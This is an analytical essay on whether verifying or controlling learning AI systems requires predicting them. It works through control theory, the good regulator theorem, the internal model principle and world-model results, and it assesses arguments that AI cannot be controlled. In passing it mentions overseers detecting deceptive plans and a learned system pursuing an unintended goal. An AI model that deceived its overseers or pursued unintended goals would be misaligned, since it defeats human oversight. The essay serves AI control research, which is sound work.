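# Whether Verifying AI Systems Requires Predicting Them, and Whether Unpredictable Learned Behaviour Rules Out Safety Guarantees

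## The argument and the meanings of prediction, verification and guarantee

Engineers who write software for aircraft or railway signals often have to show in advance that it will never do certain things. For some programs they can do this by proof: they write down exactly what the program must not do, and then demonstrate mathematically that no run of the program does it. Whether anyone can do the same for artificial intelligence is disputed. Most AI systems get their behaviour from training on data, some go on learning while in use, and future ones may rewrite parts of themselves. Several writers have concluded that safety guarantees for such systems are impossible in principle, and they rest that conclusion on unpredictability. In numbered form the argument is:

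1. Keeping a system safe, or showing that it is safe, requires predicting what it will do.
2. Nobody can predict what a system that learns or modifies itself will do.
3. So no guarantee of safety is possible for such a system.

Gerwin Klein, who specialises in mathematically checking software, states nearly the whole argument in one sentence, quoted in Roman Yampolskiy's *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016). If someone wants a system that can behave in truly unexpected ways, Klein says, "then by definition you cannot verify that it is safe". The argument is valid only if "predict" means the same thing in both premises, and the writers who defend the premises do not all use the word in the same sense.

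### Who holds which part

The clearest defence of the claim that safety requires prediction comes from Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest. They argue that the "prediction problem" is more fundamental than the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems whose values match human ones, because knowing that a system is aligned already involves knowing what kinds of states it will work towards. They grant that predicting every output would defeat the purpose of having the system, so they ask only for a prediction of whether its behaviour tends to bring about states in some target set. That set can be as modest as "the system does not lie to its operators". They are tentative about whether such prediction is possible. They say the problem "may be insoluble", but their own argument from the nature of deliberation does not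 rule out probabilistic predictions. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* likewise asks only for the prediction of "some aspects" of behaviour. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI* makes the stronger claim that predicting a system's actions becomes impossible once the system is intelligent enough.

A small group of writers on "limits to control" goes further. Its technical argument comes from Forrest Landry. Remmelt Ellen has put it into more accessible form, and Will Petillo has contributed essays such as *Lenses of Control* (2024). Ellen, in *Limits to Control*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum that he last edited in July 2025, requires a controller to detect, model and simulate a system's effects before correcting them, so that prediction forms part of the definition of engineered control. An earlier wording of the page, *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, moved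 from the possibility of self-modification to the claim that it is "inherently undecidable" whether the builders fully determined the system's intentions. (A question is undecidable when no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case.)

Ellen's definitions affect how far his conclusion reaches. His argument concerns fully autonomous AI, which he defines as an assembly of artificial components that keeps learning new functions and needs no humans. He counts such AI as safe if the conditions it causes stay within the range humans can survive, in theory forever and in practice for hundreds of years. Proving that this kind of safety is impossible would not settle whether a particular model can be kept from sending a particular command this year. A commenter on Ellen's 2023 post *The Control Problem* objected that his considerations pointed at best to practical unsolvability, not logical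 impossibility. Ellen replied that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development, which may well be true but is a different conclusion from line 3.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defends something close to all three lines, though he does not derive them from one another. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concluded that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI" and never "100% Safe AI", and the journal paper that followed, Yampolskiy (2022), concluded that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sorted dozens of impossibility claims by the mechanism behind them. They put the unpredictability of superhuman AI under induction, which covers the limits on what finite experience can support, and questioned how to define "superhuman". They put unverifiability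 under deduction, which covers the limits on what can be proved. On their classification, then, unverifiability has separate grounds and does not follow from unpredictability alone.

### Full, property and statistical prediction

A small program shows the difference between the meanings of "predict". It repeatedly draws a whole number *k* at random from 1 to 50 and prints 2*k*.

*Full prediction* means knowing every future state or action of a system in advance. No one can fully predict this program without access to the source of the random numbers. The best guess at the next output is right one time in 50, and the chance of guessing the next ten outputs in order is about one in 10¹⁷.

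*Property prediction* is knowing in advance whether a stated property will hold, without knowing the individual actions. For example, the program is certain never to print an odd number, because twice any whole number is even, whichever *k* comes up. Computer scientists call a property that stays true through every permitted step an *invariant*.

*Statistical prediction* is an estimate, with an error bound, of how often something will happen. In questions of safety, it is an estimate of how often a property will fail. If a system outputs each even number from 2 to 100 with probability 1/50, the number 36 should appear about 200 times in 10,000 independent outputs. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so the count should fall between 172 and 228 in about 95% of such runs.

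Now suppose an outsider cannot read the program and sees only 10,000 numbers it has printed, all even. If the program printed odd numbers with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.0003. The outsider can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that odd numbers make up fewer than 3 outputs in 10,000. But this claim holds only if later outputs come from the same process as the earlier ones. A program with an extra line that prints 7 after the millionth output would have passed the same test.

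Safety, as these writers define it, calls for property prediction. Brcic and Yampolskiy define a system as safe if it never leaves a desired subset of its possible states, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's target set is the same idea. If *s*ₜ is the state at time *t* and *T* is the set of acceptable states, safety is the claim that *s*ₜ lies in *T* for every *t*. Someone can know this without knowing any individual *s*ₜ. Haider uses a stricter notion in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*. She defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions together with total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. By that definition, nobody completely controls the even-number program either, although it can never break its rule.

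Each of the argument's two premises is plausible under a different meaning of "predict". If it means full prediction, it is easy to accept that learning systems are unpredictable, but safety does not always require prediction, as the even-number program shows. If it means property prediction, the premise that safety requires prediction is close to a truism, because guaranteeing a property means knowing that it will hold. The argument then depends on showing that nobody can know such properties of a learning system. Yampolskiy's definition of unpredictability does not show this, because it concerns the specific actions a system will take to reach its objectives, and he adds that better-than-random statistical analysis remains possible.

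The toy program is easy because its property follows from a short argument. But for some systems, the quickest way to learn whether a property holds may be to follow every step, and then property prediction is as hard as full prediction. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* addresses this case when it treats prediction as knowing the result of a computation without running it. Whether a given AI system is such a case depends on the system and the property.

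### Why trained networks are harder to read

Anyone can see that the program prints even numbers, because a person wrote "print 2*k*". A neural network has no comparable line. It is a function *f*(*x*; *w*), where *x* is the input and *w* is a long list of numbers, the weights. Programmers write the general form of *f*, mostly multiplications and additions with simple non-linear steps between them. They also write a procedure for fitting the weights. In the usual method a computer measures the average error *L*(*w*) on a set of training examples, works out in which direction a small change of the weights would reduce it, and makes that change:

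*w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*),

where *η* sets the size of the step and ∇*L* is the slope of the error. It repeats this a great many times. The behaviour that comes out depends on the fitted numbers, and nobody has written a rule such as "never do B" anywhere in them.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this point to argue against relying on knowledge of a system's goals instead of predicting its behaviour. They grant that hard-wiring a goal would solve the prediction problem, but argue that the systems most likely to lead to general intelligence minimise an error function over inputs and outputs and have no hard-coded goals beyond it. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its designers think it has learned to solve labyrinths, but when given red paint, it covers the floor with it, because it had learned to prefer red ground. Both lessons fit the training examples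 equally well and lead to different behaviour only outside them.

A network with fixed weights is still a definite calculation that anyone with a copy can repeat, apart from any deliberate random sampling of outputs. But there is no short, readable way to work out from the weights whether the network has the property of interest. The premise about learning systems also covers systems that differ in how long a check on them stays valid. Many networks keep the same weights after training, and a sound check on one of these stays valid as long as the weights don't change. Other systems keep learning in use, or engage in *self-modification*, changing their own code, weights or learning rule. A check on one of these may stop being valid at the next change, unless it also covered the possible changes.

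### Specification, verification and feedback

A *specification* is an exact statement of what a system must or must not do, such as "every printed number is divisible by 2". *Verification* means establishing, by proof or exhaustive check, that a system meets a written specification. An engineer can verify the small program by trying all 50 values of *k* or by using the argument about doubling, which would still work if *k* ranged over infinitely many numbers. Verification does not cover harms that nobody thought to include in the specification.

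*Feedback control* is a different activity, in which a controller measures a system's state and acts to reduce the difference between that state and a target. A thermostat is the standard example. The room it heats is the *plant*, the system being controlled, and someone opening a window is a *disturbance*, an outside influence that the controller does not choose. The thermostat works without a forecast of when the window will open. Line 1 of the argument joins "keeping safe" and "showing safe" with an "or", and the thermostat suggests that they may need different amounts of foresight. To show beforehand that the room will never drop below 15 degrees, an engineer has to know something about how cold it can get outside and how strong the heater is. Neither fact is a minute-by-minute forecast of the room's temperature.

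### Absolute, conditional and probabilistic guarantees

A *safety guarantee* is a justified claim that a specification will hold. An *absolute* guarantee would depend on no assumptions. Yampolskiy's 2016 paper gives a general argument against absolute guarantees. Someone or something has to check a proof, and the checker may be faulty and need checking in turn. The chain usually ends with a human whom nobody can verify, so confidence can approach certainty but never reach it.

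This seems right, but the regress has nothing to do with learning or AI, since it also applies to long division and the even-number program. Yampolskiy does not always apply such a strict standard. In 2020 he wrote that engineers can verify a static tic-tac-toe program at the level of its source code, and that it is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". If that program counts as verified, the guarantee worth arguing about is one that meets a weaker standard.

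A *conditional* guarantee holds if its stated assumptions hold. The proof about even numbers assumes that the compiler translates the program correctly and that the hardware runs it correctly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", and adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. It therefore matters which part of a system a guarantee covers. *Containment Verification* (2026) offers a guarantee about the software boundary around a model. It holds for every action the model could emit, provided that a machine-checked proof succeeds and the modelled boundary matches the real one.

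A *probabilistic* guarantee puts an upper limit on how often, or with what probability, the system will violate its specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a quantitative safety guarantee to include both proofs and probabilistic bounds. Three components produce the guarantee: a safety specification, a model of the world, and a verifier that checks the system's behaviour in that model against the specification. The world model need not be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system.

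Some defenders of the argument reply that only certainty is enough when human survival is at stake. Yampolskiy holds that there is no such thing as partial safety for existential impacts. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a more exact demand for probabilistic predictions that provably fall within an error margin fixed beforehand. They know of no reliable way to produce such predictions for systems likely to be generally intelligent. Their demand is more useful than Yampolskiy's because a method could in principle meet it. But both positions move the dispute from whether a guarantee is possible to how strong it must be.

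### Judging every system and judging one

Proofs of impossibility in this field often concern a method that must work on all programs. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use calculators to show that such a proof may imply little about any particular program. No general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves like a calculator. This is because someone can always write a program whose behaviour depends on whether some other program ever halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. People nevertheless build reliable calculators, and the proof does not rule out a machine that its makers designed so that they could check it.

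A verifier is the person or program that judges whether a system is safe. It is *sound* if it never certifies an unsafe system and *complete* if it certifies every safe one. A developer with one design to approve does not need a complete verifier, because if a sound verifier rejects the design, the developer can simplify it and submit it again.

Yampolskiy accepts the distinction in theory. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the task is fortunately not to start with a highly intelligent machine and work out how to control it. Yampolskiy replies that in practice it will be. He notes that a leading machine-learning conference draws some 10,000 people and a safety workshop there perhaps 100, and he infers that about 1% of researchers care about safety. Even if they were ten times as productive as the rest, he calculates, they would have about a 9% chance of building the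 first general AI, which leaves a 91% chance that nobody designs it with safety in mind. Workshop attendance is a crude proxy for who will build what, and the calculation concerns whether anyone will make the effort to build a checkable system, not whether one can exist.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a highly intelligent system can probably run any program, as large language models with external memory already can, and that this puts it outside the class of systems for which strict proof is available. They place the burden on developers to find reliable ways of building intelligent systems that are not universal in this sense. But they also state a looser condition, that the system's *harmful* behaviour must not depend on running arbitrary programs on arbitrary inputs. A system could meet this condition and still be able to run any program, provided its design kept the results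 from triggering the forbidden actions.

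## Whether a controller must contain a model of what it controls

The thermostat is a difficult case for the view that keeping a system safe requires predicting it. Landry, Ellen and Petillo's reply starts from their account of what control consists of.

### The five-step loop

On their account, controlling an AI system means repeating five steps. The controller detects what is happening through its sensors, models the surroundings from those readings, and simulates how effects will spread through them. It then compares these effects with reference values for human safety and corrects the difference through its actuators, the parts that act on the world. Remmelt Ellen requires this loop for fully autonomous AI, not for every kind of control.

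Each step of control has limits. Sensors pick up a small and noisy part of what happens. A model has to be simpler than the world, so someone must choose what to leave out and may choose wrongly. A simulation may run slower than the events it covers, and it cannot include code that the AI will learn from inputs that have not yet arrived. Actuators reach only some places. Errors at one step carry over to the next, so some consequences always escape correction. Defenders of the argument cite the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight despite procedures that should have prevented it. Engineers can add the factor they overlooked after such an accident, but the defenders argue that this never reduces the number of overlooked factors when a system keeps learning.

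They do not claim that every uncorrected effect is a disaster. Ellen grants that all control is incomplete and asks whether the available control is enough. He thinks it is not enough for AI that acts on the whole world for centuries, partly because he also claims that selection among machine components outpaces correction.

An ordinary thermostat performs three of the five steps. It detects the temperature, compares it with the setting, and corrects it by switching the heater on or off. It has no model of the room and simulates nothing, so it compares the setting with the present temperature rather than a forecast. It accounts for almost none of the consequences of its actions, such as damp or a higher gas bill, yet it keeps the room near 20 degrees. So a controller's failure to account for some consequences shows that it will break its specification only if the specification covers those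 consequences.

Ellen could answer that the thermostat's task is easy. It can measure the quantity that matters, more heat always raises that quantity, and a room that is briefly too cold harms nobody. No sensor measures whether humans will survive the next century, and a controller that waits for that error to appear will act too late. This is a good answer, but it depends on what people can measure and which errors they can reverse, so it does not show that control in general needs a model. People usually cite a theorem from 1970 for that more general claim.

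### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider three quantities. An event *s* occurs in the system with a fixed probability *p*(*s*). The regulator makes a response *r*. The two together fix an outcome *z* = *ψ*(*r*, *s*). A regulator is a rule that gives the probability *p*(*r*|*s*) of each response to each event, which means that it sees *s* perfectly. Success means making the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

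*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*).

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is zero when the same outcome always occurs. A regulator is optimal if no other rule gives a lower *H*(*Z*), and Conant and Ashby call an optimal regulator simplest if it never randomises unnecessarily. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response *r* to a given event *s*, so that *r* = *h*(*s*) for some mapping *h*.

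In the theorem, the regulator is a model of the system only in the sense that its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping *h*". Conant and Ashby had looked for a more natural definition. They considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, then a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, then a subway map on which only the connections are right, and found no boundary between models and other things. They admitted that, with so many definitions available, one might seem able to make almost any such claim true by adjusting them.

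A three-state example shows how little the mapping has to contain. Let *s* be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, let *r* be 0, 1 or 2, and let the outcome be *z* = (*s* − *r*) mod 3, the remainder when *s* − *r* is divided by 3.

| | *r* = 0 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| *s* = 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| *s* = 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A regulator that always plays 0 leaves the three outcomes equally likely, with an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. One that copies *s* always gets *z* = 0, so the entropy is zero.

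The proof is easiest to see with a regulator that copies *s*, except that when *s* = 0 it tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 with probability 5/6 and 2 with probability 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. Moving probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one always lowers entropy, so the regulator does better if it always chooses 0 when *s* = 0. By the same reasoning, no optimal regulator chooses at random between responses that lead to different outcomes for the same event. Some optimal regulators may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity and remove it by picking one of the responses, which leaves a mapping from events to responses.

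The best regulator here is a lookup table with three rows. It contains nothing about what causes *s*, and it doesn't contain the rule (*s* − *r*) mod 3, which only the designer needed to know. It also doesn't predict the next *s*, because the setting doesn't involve time.

Alfred Harwood points out in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) that the best regulator may give the same response to every event. If event *s* and response *r* produced the outcome (*s* × *r*) mod 3, a regulator that always chose *r* = 0 would always get 0. Similarly, a closed blackout blind keeps a room dark however bright it is outside. A constant response is still a mapping from *s* to *r*, so it counts as a "model" in the theorem's sense, but nobody could learn anything about *s* from it, and Harwood does not think it sensible to call it a model.

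A regulator also counts as "good" here if it keeps the outcome consistent, whether or not anyone wants that outcome. In the three-state case, a regulator that plays one more than *s* (and 0 when *s* = 2) gets the outcome 2 every time, so it is as good as the copier by this measure, even if 2 is the outcome everyone wanted to avoid. Harwood repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that would count as good because it reliably holds a room at 350 °F.

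### Whether an overseer must be as complex as the AI

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the theorem to argue against the hope of predicting an AI system's behaviour probabilistically. They take it to mean that anything that controls a system subject to random perturbations must be structurally isomorphic to that system, with parts and relations that correspond exactly to the system's own. An overseer would then have to be about as complex as the AI, and people would need to predict the overseer just as much. They call this a good initial case that needs further discussion.

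Conant and Ashby's theorem does not generally require a regulator to be as complex as its system, because the mapping in the theorem can send many events to one response. Suppose *s* is any whole number from 0 to 999,999, *r* is the regulator's response, and the outcome is (*s* − *r*) mod 2. The best regulator plays 0 when *s* is even and 1 when *s* is odd, which keeps the outcome at 0. It needs only the last digit of *s*, and it has two responses for a million states. The stricter reading is understandable, since the word "isomorphic" appears in Conant and Ashby's summary of their paper.

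There are other gaps between the theorem and the conclusion. The theorem concerns regulators that reach the lowest possible entropy, whereas an overseer only has to keep outcomes inside an acceptable set. Conant and Ashby begin with such a set of good events before switching to entropy. The theorem is also about regulation, not prediction. The copier responds to an event it has already seen, and someone who only estimates how often an AI will fail isn't regulating anything.

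Their worry does hold when every difference between states matters, as in the three-state example, where a regulator with only two responses cannot get the entropy below 0.92 bits. If safety similarly depended on most of the fine distinctions inside an AI system, an overseer would need a correspondingly large range of responses. How many of those distinctions matter depends on the specification. An overseer can block payments above a limit by reading one number, but it may have to follow most of the reasoning in a long plan to judge whether the plan is deceptive.

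### Repairs to the theorem

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth called the 1970 paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. He then asked what would make something like the title true.

Wentworth's first repair gives the regulator some data *X* instead of the state *S*. If the data determine the state exactly, the simplest best regulator behaves as though it first worked out *S* and then chose its response from *S* alone. If the data leave some doubt, and the regulator maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy, it behaves as though it first worked out the posterior, the probability of each state given the data. Wentworth claims only that the two are equivalent, because a regulator that gives the same responses may never compute the posterior. He was unsure whether the result with imperfect data also held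 for entropy, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later gave a version that does.

Wentworth's second repair gives conditions under which the regulator must store a model. Suppose a forecaster reads the instruments at noon and leaves a note for the evening shift, without knowing whether a pilot or a farmer will call. The note should be as short as possible while still letting the evening shift give the best possible answer to any question that comes. Wentworth proves that the note must contain exactly the posterior over states of the weather, in some encoding, if the possible questions are varied enough that any two different posteriors lead to different best answers on at least one of them. The result requires optimal decisions, information that arrives in stages, a need to store as little of it as possible, and this variety of later tasks.

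A forecaster's note can be one word if the only question anyone will ask is whether to cover the strawberries tonight, but it must contain more if unknown callers might ask other questions. An overseer that enforces one fixed rule is closer to the first case. Wentworth's theorem gives a reason to expect models inside systems that must be ready for many tasks, and the overseer need not be such a system.

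Researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model inside. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) show that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model. This model is part of the observer's interpretation, and nobody needs to have built it into the agent.

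### Integral control and the internal model principle

Harwood illustrates the 1970 theorem mainly with a thermostat that measures changes in the outside temperature, the event *s*. Most thermostats instead measure the room temperature, the outcome *z*. Conant and Ashby claimed that their theorem also covered this arrangement, but Wentworth says in the comments on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* that its content is trivial for feedback control. Commenters on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* argued over whether the theorem's setting fits closed control loops at all.

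Conant and Ashby also criticised feedback, or regulation by error, as "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because the regulator can respond only after an error has occurred. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain increases heat production after the blood has cooled, but nerves in the skin sense cold air and usually start the response before the blood cools. They are right about the order of events, but a controller that waits for an error need not leave a lasting one, as a standard piece of engineering shows.

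Take a room at its target of 20 degrees, and suppose that at time zero a constant heat leak of unknown size *d* opens. If *u* is the heating, with both *u* and *d* measured in degrees per hour, the temperature *T* obeys

d*T*/d*t* = *u* − *d*.

Let the error be *e* = 20 − *T*. A *proportional* controller heats in proportion to the error, say *u* = 2*e*. The room settles when heating equals leak, so if the leak is 3 degrees per hour, it settles with an error of 1.5 degrees and stays at 18.5. *Integral control* adds a running total *z* of past error:

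*u* = 2*e* + *z*, d*z*/d*t* = *e*.

While any error remains, the total keeps changing, so the room can settle only when the error is zero. With the same leak, the error after *t* hours is 3*t* × exp(−*t*). It reaches 1.1 degrees after one hour, falls to 0.1 after five, and then continues towards zero.

No step in this rule measures or calculates the leak. In the example *z* does settle at 3, so someone could read the size of the leak from it afterwards. But if the heater delivered only 70% of the heat requested, *z* would settle at about 4.3 and the error would still vanish. The total settles at whatever value removes the error, whether the cause is a leak, a weak heater or both. Suppose instead that an engineer measured the leak correctly and set *u* = 2*e* + 3. If the heater were 10% weaker than expected, the room would stay about 0.17 degrees too cold, so this controller would do worse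 than the first despite its accurate estimate of the leak.

The integrator, the part that keeps the total, does still contain a model in one sense. A constant leak obeys the equation d*d*/d*t* = 0. When the error is zero, the integrator obeys the same equation, d*z*/d*t* = 0, so it can hold the heating at any constant level. This equation describes every constant leak, whatever its size. If the leak instead grew by half a degree per hour every hour, this controller would leave a permanent error of half a degree. To remove that error, an engineer could add a second integrator and retune the controller. For a disturbance that rises and falls daily, the controller would need a component that oscillates with the same period.

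Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the general result, the *internal model principle*, in 1976. They considered linear systems whose laws do not change over time, and controllers that drive the error to zero and keep the loop stable even when certain features of the plant differ slightly from the design. They showed that every such controller must use feedback of the quantity it regulates and contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances and targets.

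Unlike the good regulator theorem, this result does require the controller to contain something that can reasonably be called a model. The controller must contain the form of the disturbance, but not its size or timing, and it doesn't need a replica of the room. It needs this model only to remove the error completely. If the specification requires the room to stay above 15 degrees, the proportional controller meets it without an internal model, despite an error of 1.5 degrees.

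The principle also partly supports Ellen's position. A persistent disturbance of a kind the designer did not provide for can leave a persistent error, and nobody can list the equations that generate everything a learning system might do. Whether the error is dangerous depends on its size, which depends on bounds on the disturbance and on delays in the control loop.

### Agents that contain world models

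A newer theorem, in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), appears to revive the claim that competence requires a model. The paper defines a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, to the probability *P* that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. Others use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and several other things, and that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

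They assume an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and with transition probabilities that never change. The agent sees the state fully, chooses without randomness, and accepts goals made of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal it succeeds with at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible probability. Nothing is assumed about how the agent works inside. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices then determine an estimate of every transition probability, with an error of at most

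√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

The method estimates the probability *P* that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ by making the agent choose between two goals. A tester tells the agent to try *a* in *s* 100 times, and to signal with its first move whether it will aim to land in *s*′ at most *k* times or more than *k* times. A competent agent picks "more than *k*" when *k* is small and "at most *k*" when *k* is large. If it switches at around *k* = 30, then *P* is about 0.3. In experiments, the method recovered accurate models even from agents that fell well short of the assumed competence.

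The bound is looser relative to *P* for rare transitions, which matters for safety. With *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1, it is about 0.07 when *P* = 0.5, but about 0.005 when *P* = 0.001, five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with limited horizons or imperfect performance need not have learned such rare transitions. They also prove that if an agent's goals concern only the next step, its choices give no useful estimate of *P*, even if it is optimal at those goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main result to agents that randomise and to environments they only partly observe, and shows that a smaller range of goals is enough. For agents that randomise, the proof needs *δ* below one half, and the estimates are less accurate.

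In both papers, the model is the agent's model of its environment. It consists of probabilities, so it supports statistical but not full prediction. Neither result requires an overseer to have a model of the agent. The results may even help an overseer, who can recover part of what an agent has learned about the world by questioning it from outside.

The theorem could apply to an overseer only if the AI system were the overseer's environment and the overseer could steer it towards a wide range of long sequences of goals. An overseer that enforces one rule does not need that ability. An AI system that keeps learning would also violate the theorem's assumption that transition probabilities never change.

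## How much must be known in advance for feedback to work

The integral controller removed a heat leak that nobody had measured, but the engineer who designed it still knew something in advance, such as that heating makes the room warmer and roughly how fast. A system with a single number as its state is simple enough to calculate how much of this knowledge feedback needs. Let

*x*(*t*+1) = *a* *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) + *d*(*t*).

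The state *x* should stay near zero, *u* is the controller's action, and *d* is a disturbance. We can't forecast *d*, but we know its size never exceeds 0.1. If *a* = 1.5, then without control a deviation grows by half at every step, and a system that starts at zero could be anywhere within 665 of zero after 20 steps.

### A plant that the designer knows roughly

Suppose *a* is exactly 1.5 and the controller sets *u* = −1.5*x*. This cancels the growth, so *x*(*t*+1) = *d*(*t*), and the state stays within 0.1 of zero whatever the disturbances are. The designer can be certain of this even without being able to forecast any of them. Control also makes the system more predictable here, since it reduces the state's maximum distance from zero from 665 to 0.1. According to line 1 of the argument, control depends on prior prediction, but in this case most of the predictability results from the control.

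Now suppose the designer knows only that *a* lies within 0.4 of 1.5. The same rule leaves a remainder:

*x*(*t*+1) = (*a* − 1.5) *x*(*t*) + *d*(*t*).

If the state is within a distance *b* of zero, it will be within 0.4*b* + 0.1 at the next step. This is no more than *b* as long as *b* is at least 0.1/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17. A state that starts within 0.17 of zero therefore never leaves that range. The range is an invariant, and this short proof is a small piece of verification. The plant could change unpredictably at every step, and the bound would still hold as long as *a* stayed between 1.1 and 1.9.

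If the designer's estimate of *a* has an error of size *e*, the bound is 0.1/(1 − *e*). The bound reaches 1 when *e* = 0.9, and there is no bound when *e* = 1. If *a* is really 2.5, the rule gives *x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + *d*(*t*), so a steady disturbance of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the state at every step and the state grows without limit.

Whether this is a limit on feedback in general or only on this rule depends on how *a* behaves. If *a* is constant, a controller can estimate it from the results of its own actions and adapt. That does not work if *a* keeps jumping. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, considers a plant that switches at random between two values, *a*₁ and *a*₂, without the controller being able to see which one applies. If *p* is the probability of a switch at each step, some feedback law keeps the mean square of the state bounded if and only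 if

(*a*₂ − *a*₁)² *p*(1 − *p*) < 1.

When *p* = ½, each step is a coin toss, and feedback works only if the two values lie less than 1 from their midpoint. This is also the simple rule's limit, and no other rule can exceed it. When *p* is 0.1 or 0.9, the distance can be up to 1.67. The limit is the same for both because a plant that nearly always switches is as easy to predict as one that rarely does. So whether feedback works depends on how predictable the plant is, but only when the plant's possible behaviours lie far apart.

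### Late measurements

Suppose next that each measurement arrives one step late, so that the controller has to choose *u*(*t*) knowing *x*(*t*−1) but not *x*(*t*). The obvious rule is to act on the last measurement with a fixed gain *k*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *a* *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t*−1) + *d*(*t*).

Apart from the disturbances, the state is now a combination of terms that grow or shrink like *z*ᵗ, where *z* solves *z*² − *az* + *k* = 0. The two solutions add up to *a*. The state settles only if both are smaller than 1 in size, which makes their sum less than 2. So if *a* is 2 or more, no gain *k* can make the state settle. With *a* = 1.5, a gain of 0.7 works, although the worst sequence of disturbances can push the state to about 0.93.

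At *a* = 2.5 the controller needs a forecast. It can calculate where the state should be now from the last measurement and its own last action, and then respond to that:

*x̂*(*t*) = *a* *x*(*t*−1) + *u*(*t*−1), *u*(*t*) = −*a* *x̂*(*t*).

The forecast leaves out only the disturbance *d*(*t*−1), so it is wrong by at most 0.1. The next state is then *a* *d*(*t*−1) + *d*(*t*), which is at most 0.1 × (2.5 + 1) = 0.35.

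Control needs prediction here, but very little. The controller forecasts a single step, with a known error, and the state it forecasts already exists, because only the measurement is late. An engineer could even write the rule as *u*(*t*) = −6.25*x*(*t*−1) − 2.5*u*(*t*−1), which has no recognisable forecast in it. But the numbers in the rule still have to fit the plant, and more closely than before. Without the delay, the rule tolerated any error in *a* below 1. With the delay, the limit for this controller is 1/(1 + *a*), which is about 0.29 at *a* = 2.5.

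Longer delays make control much worse. The table gives the smallest range within which any controller can guarantee keeping the state, even with the exact value of *a*.

| Delay in steps | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 16 |
| 10 | 17 | 1,589 |

No controller can do better, because each disturbance grows for the length of the delay before the controller can detect it. Ellen's worry that corrections will come too late is sound for systems in the lower right of this table. There, a better model of the plant doesn't help, and the only remedies are to measure sooner, slow the growth or make the disturbances smaller.

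The same trade-off appears in balancing a stick on the palm of the hand. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove that the feedback loop amplifies errors in what the eye sees, at some frequency, by a factor of at least exp(*τp*), where *τ* is the delay between seeing and moving and *p* is the rate at which the stick starts to fall. With their estimated delay of about 0.3 seconds, this minimum factor is about 2.6 for a very light stick with an effective length of one metre and about 6.5 for one of 25 centimetres, which is why a short stick is harder to balance. The limit comes from the stick and the delay in the nerves, and it is the same for every linear controller that a brain could implement. Looking too low on the stick makes the amplification worse.

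### Coarse measurements

A controller can work with very crude information about the state. Suppose that *a* is again 1.5, there is no delay, and the controller learns only whether *x* is positive or negative, then pushes by 0.3 in the opposite direction. If *x* lies between 0 and 0.4, then 1.5*x* − 0.3 lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and after the disturbance the state is still within 0.4 of zero. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) gives this scheme as the known solution for bounded disturbances, and no other one-bit scheme can guarantee a smaller range.

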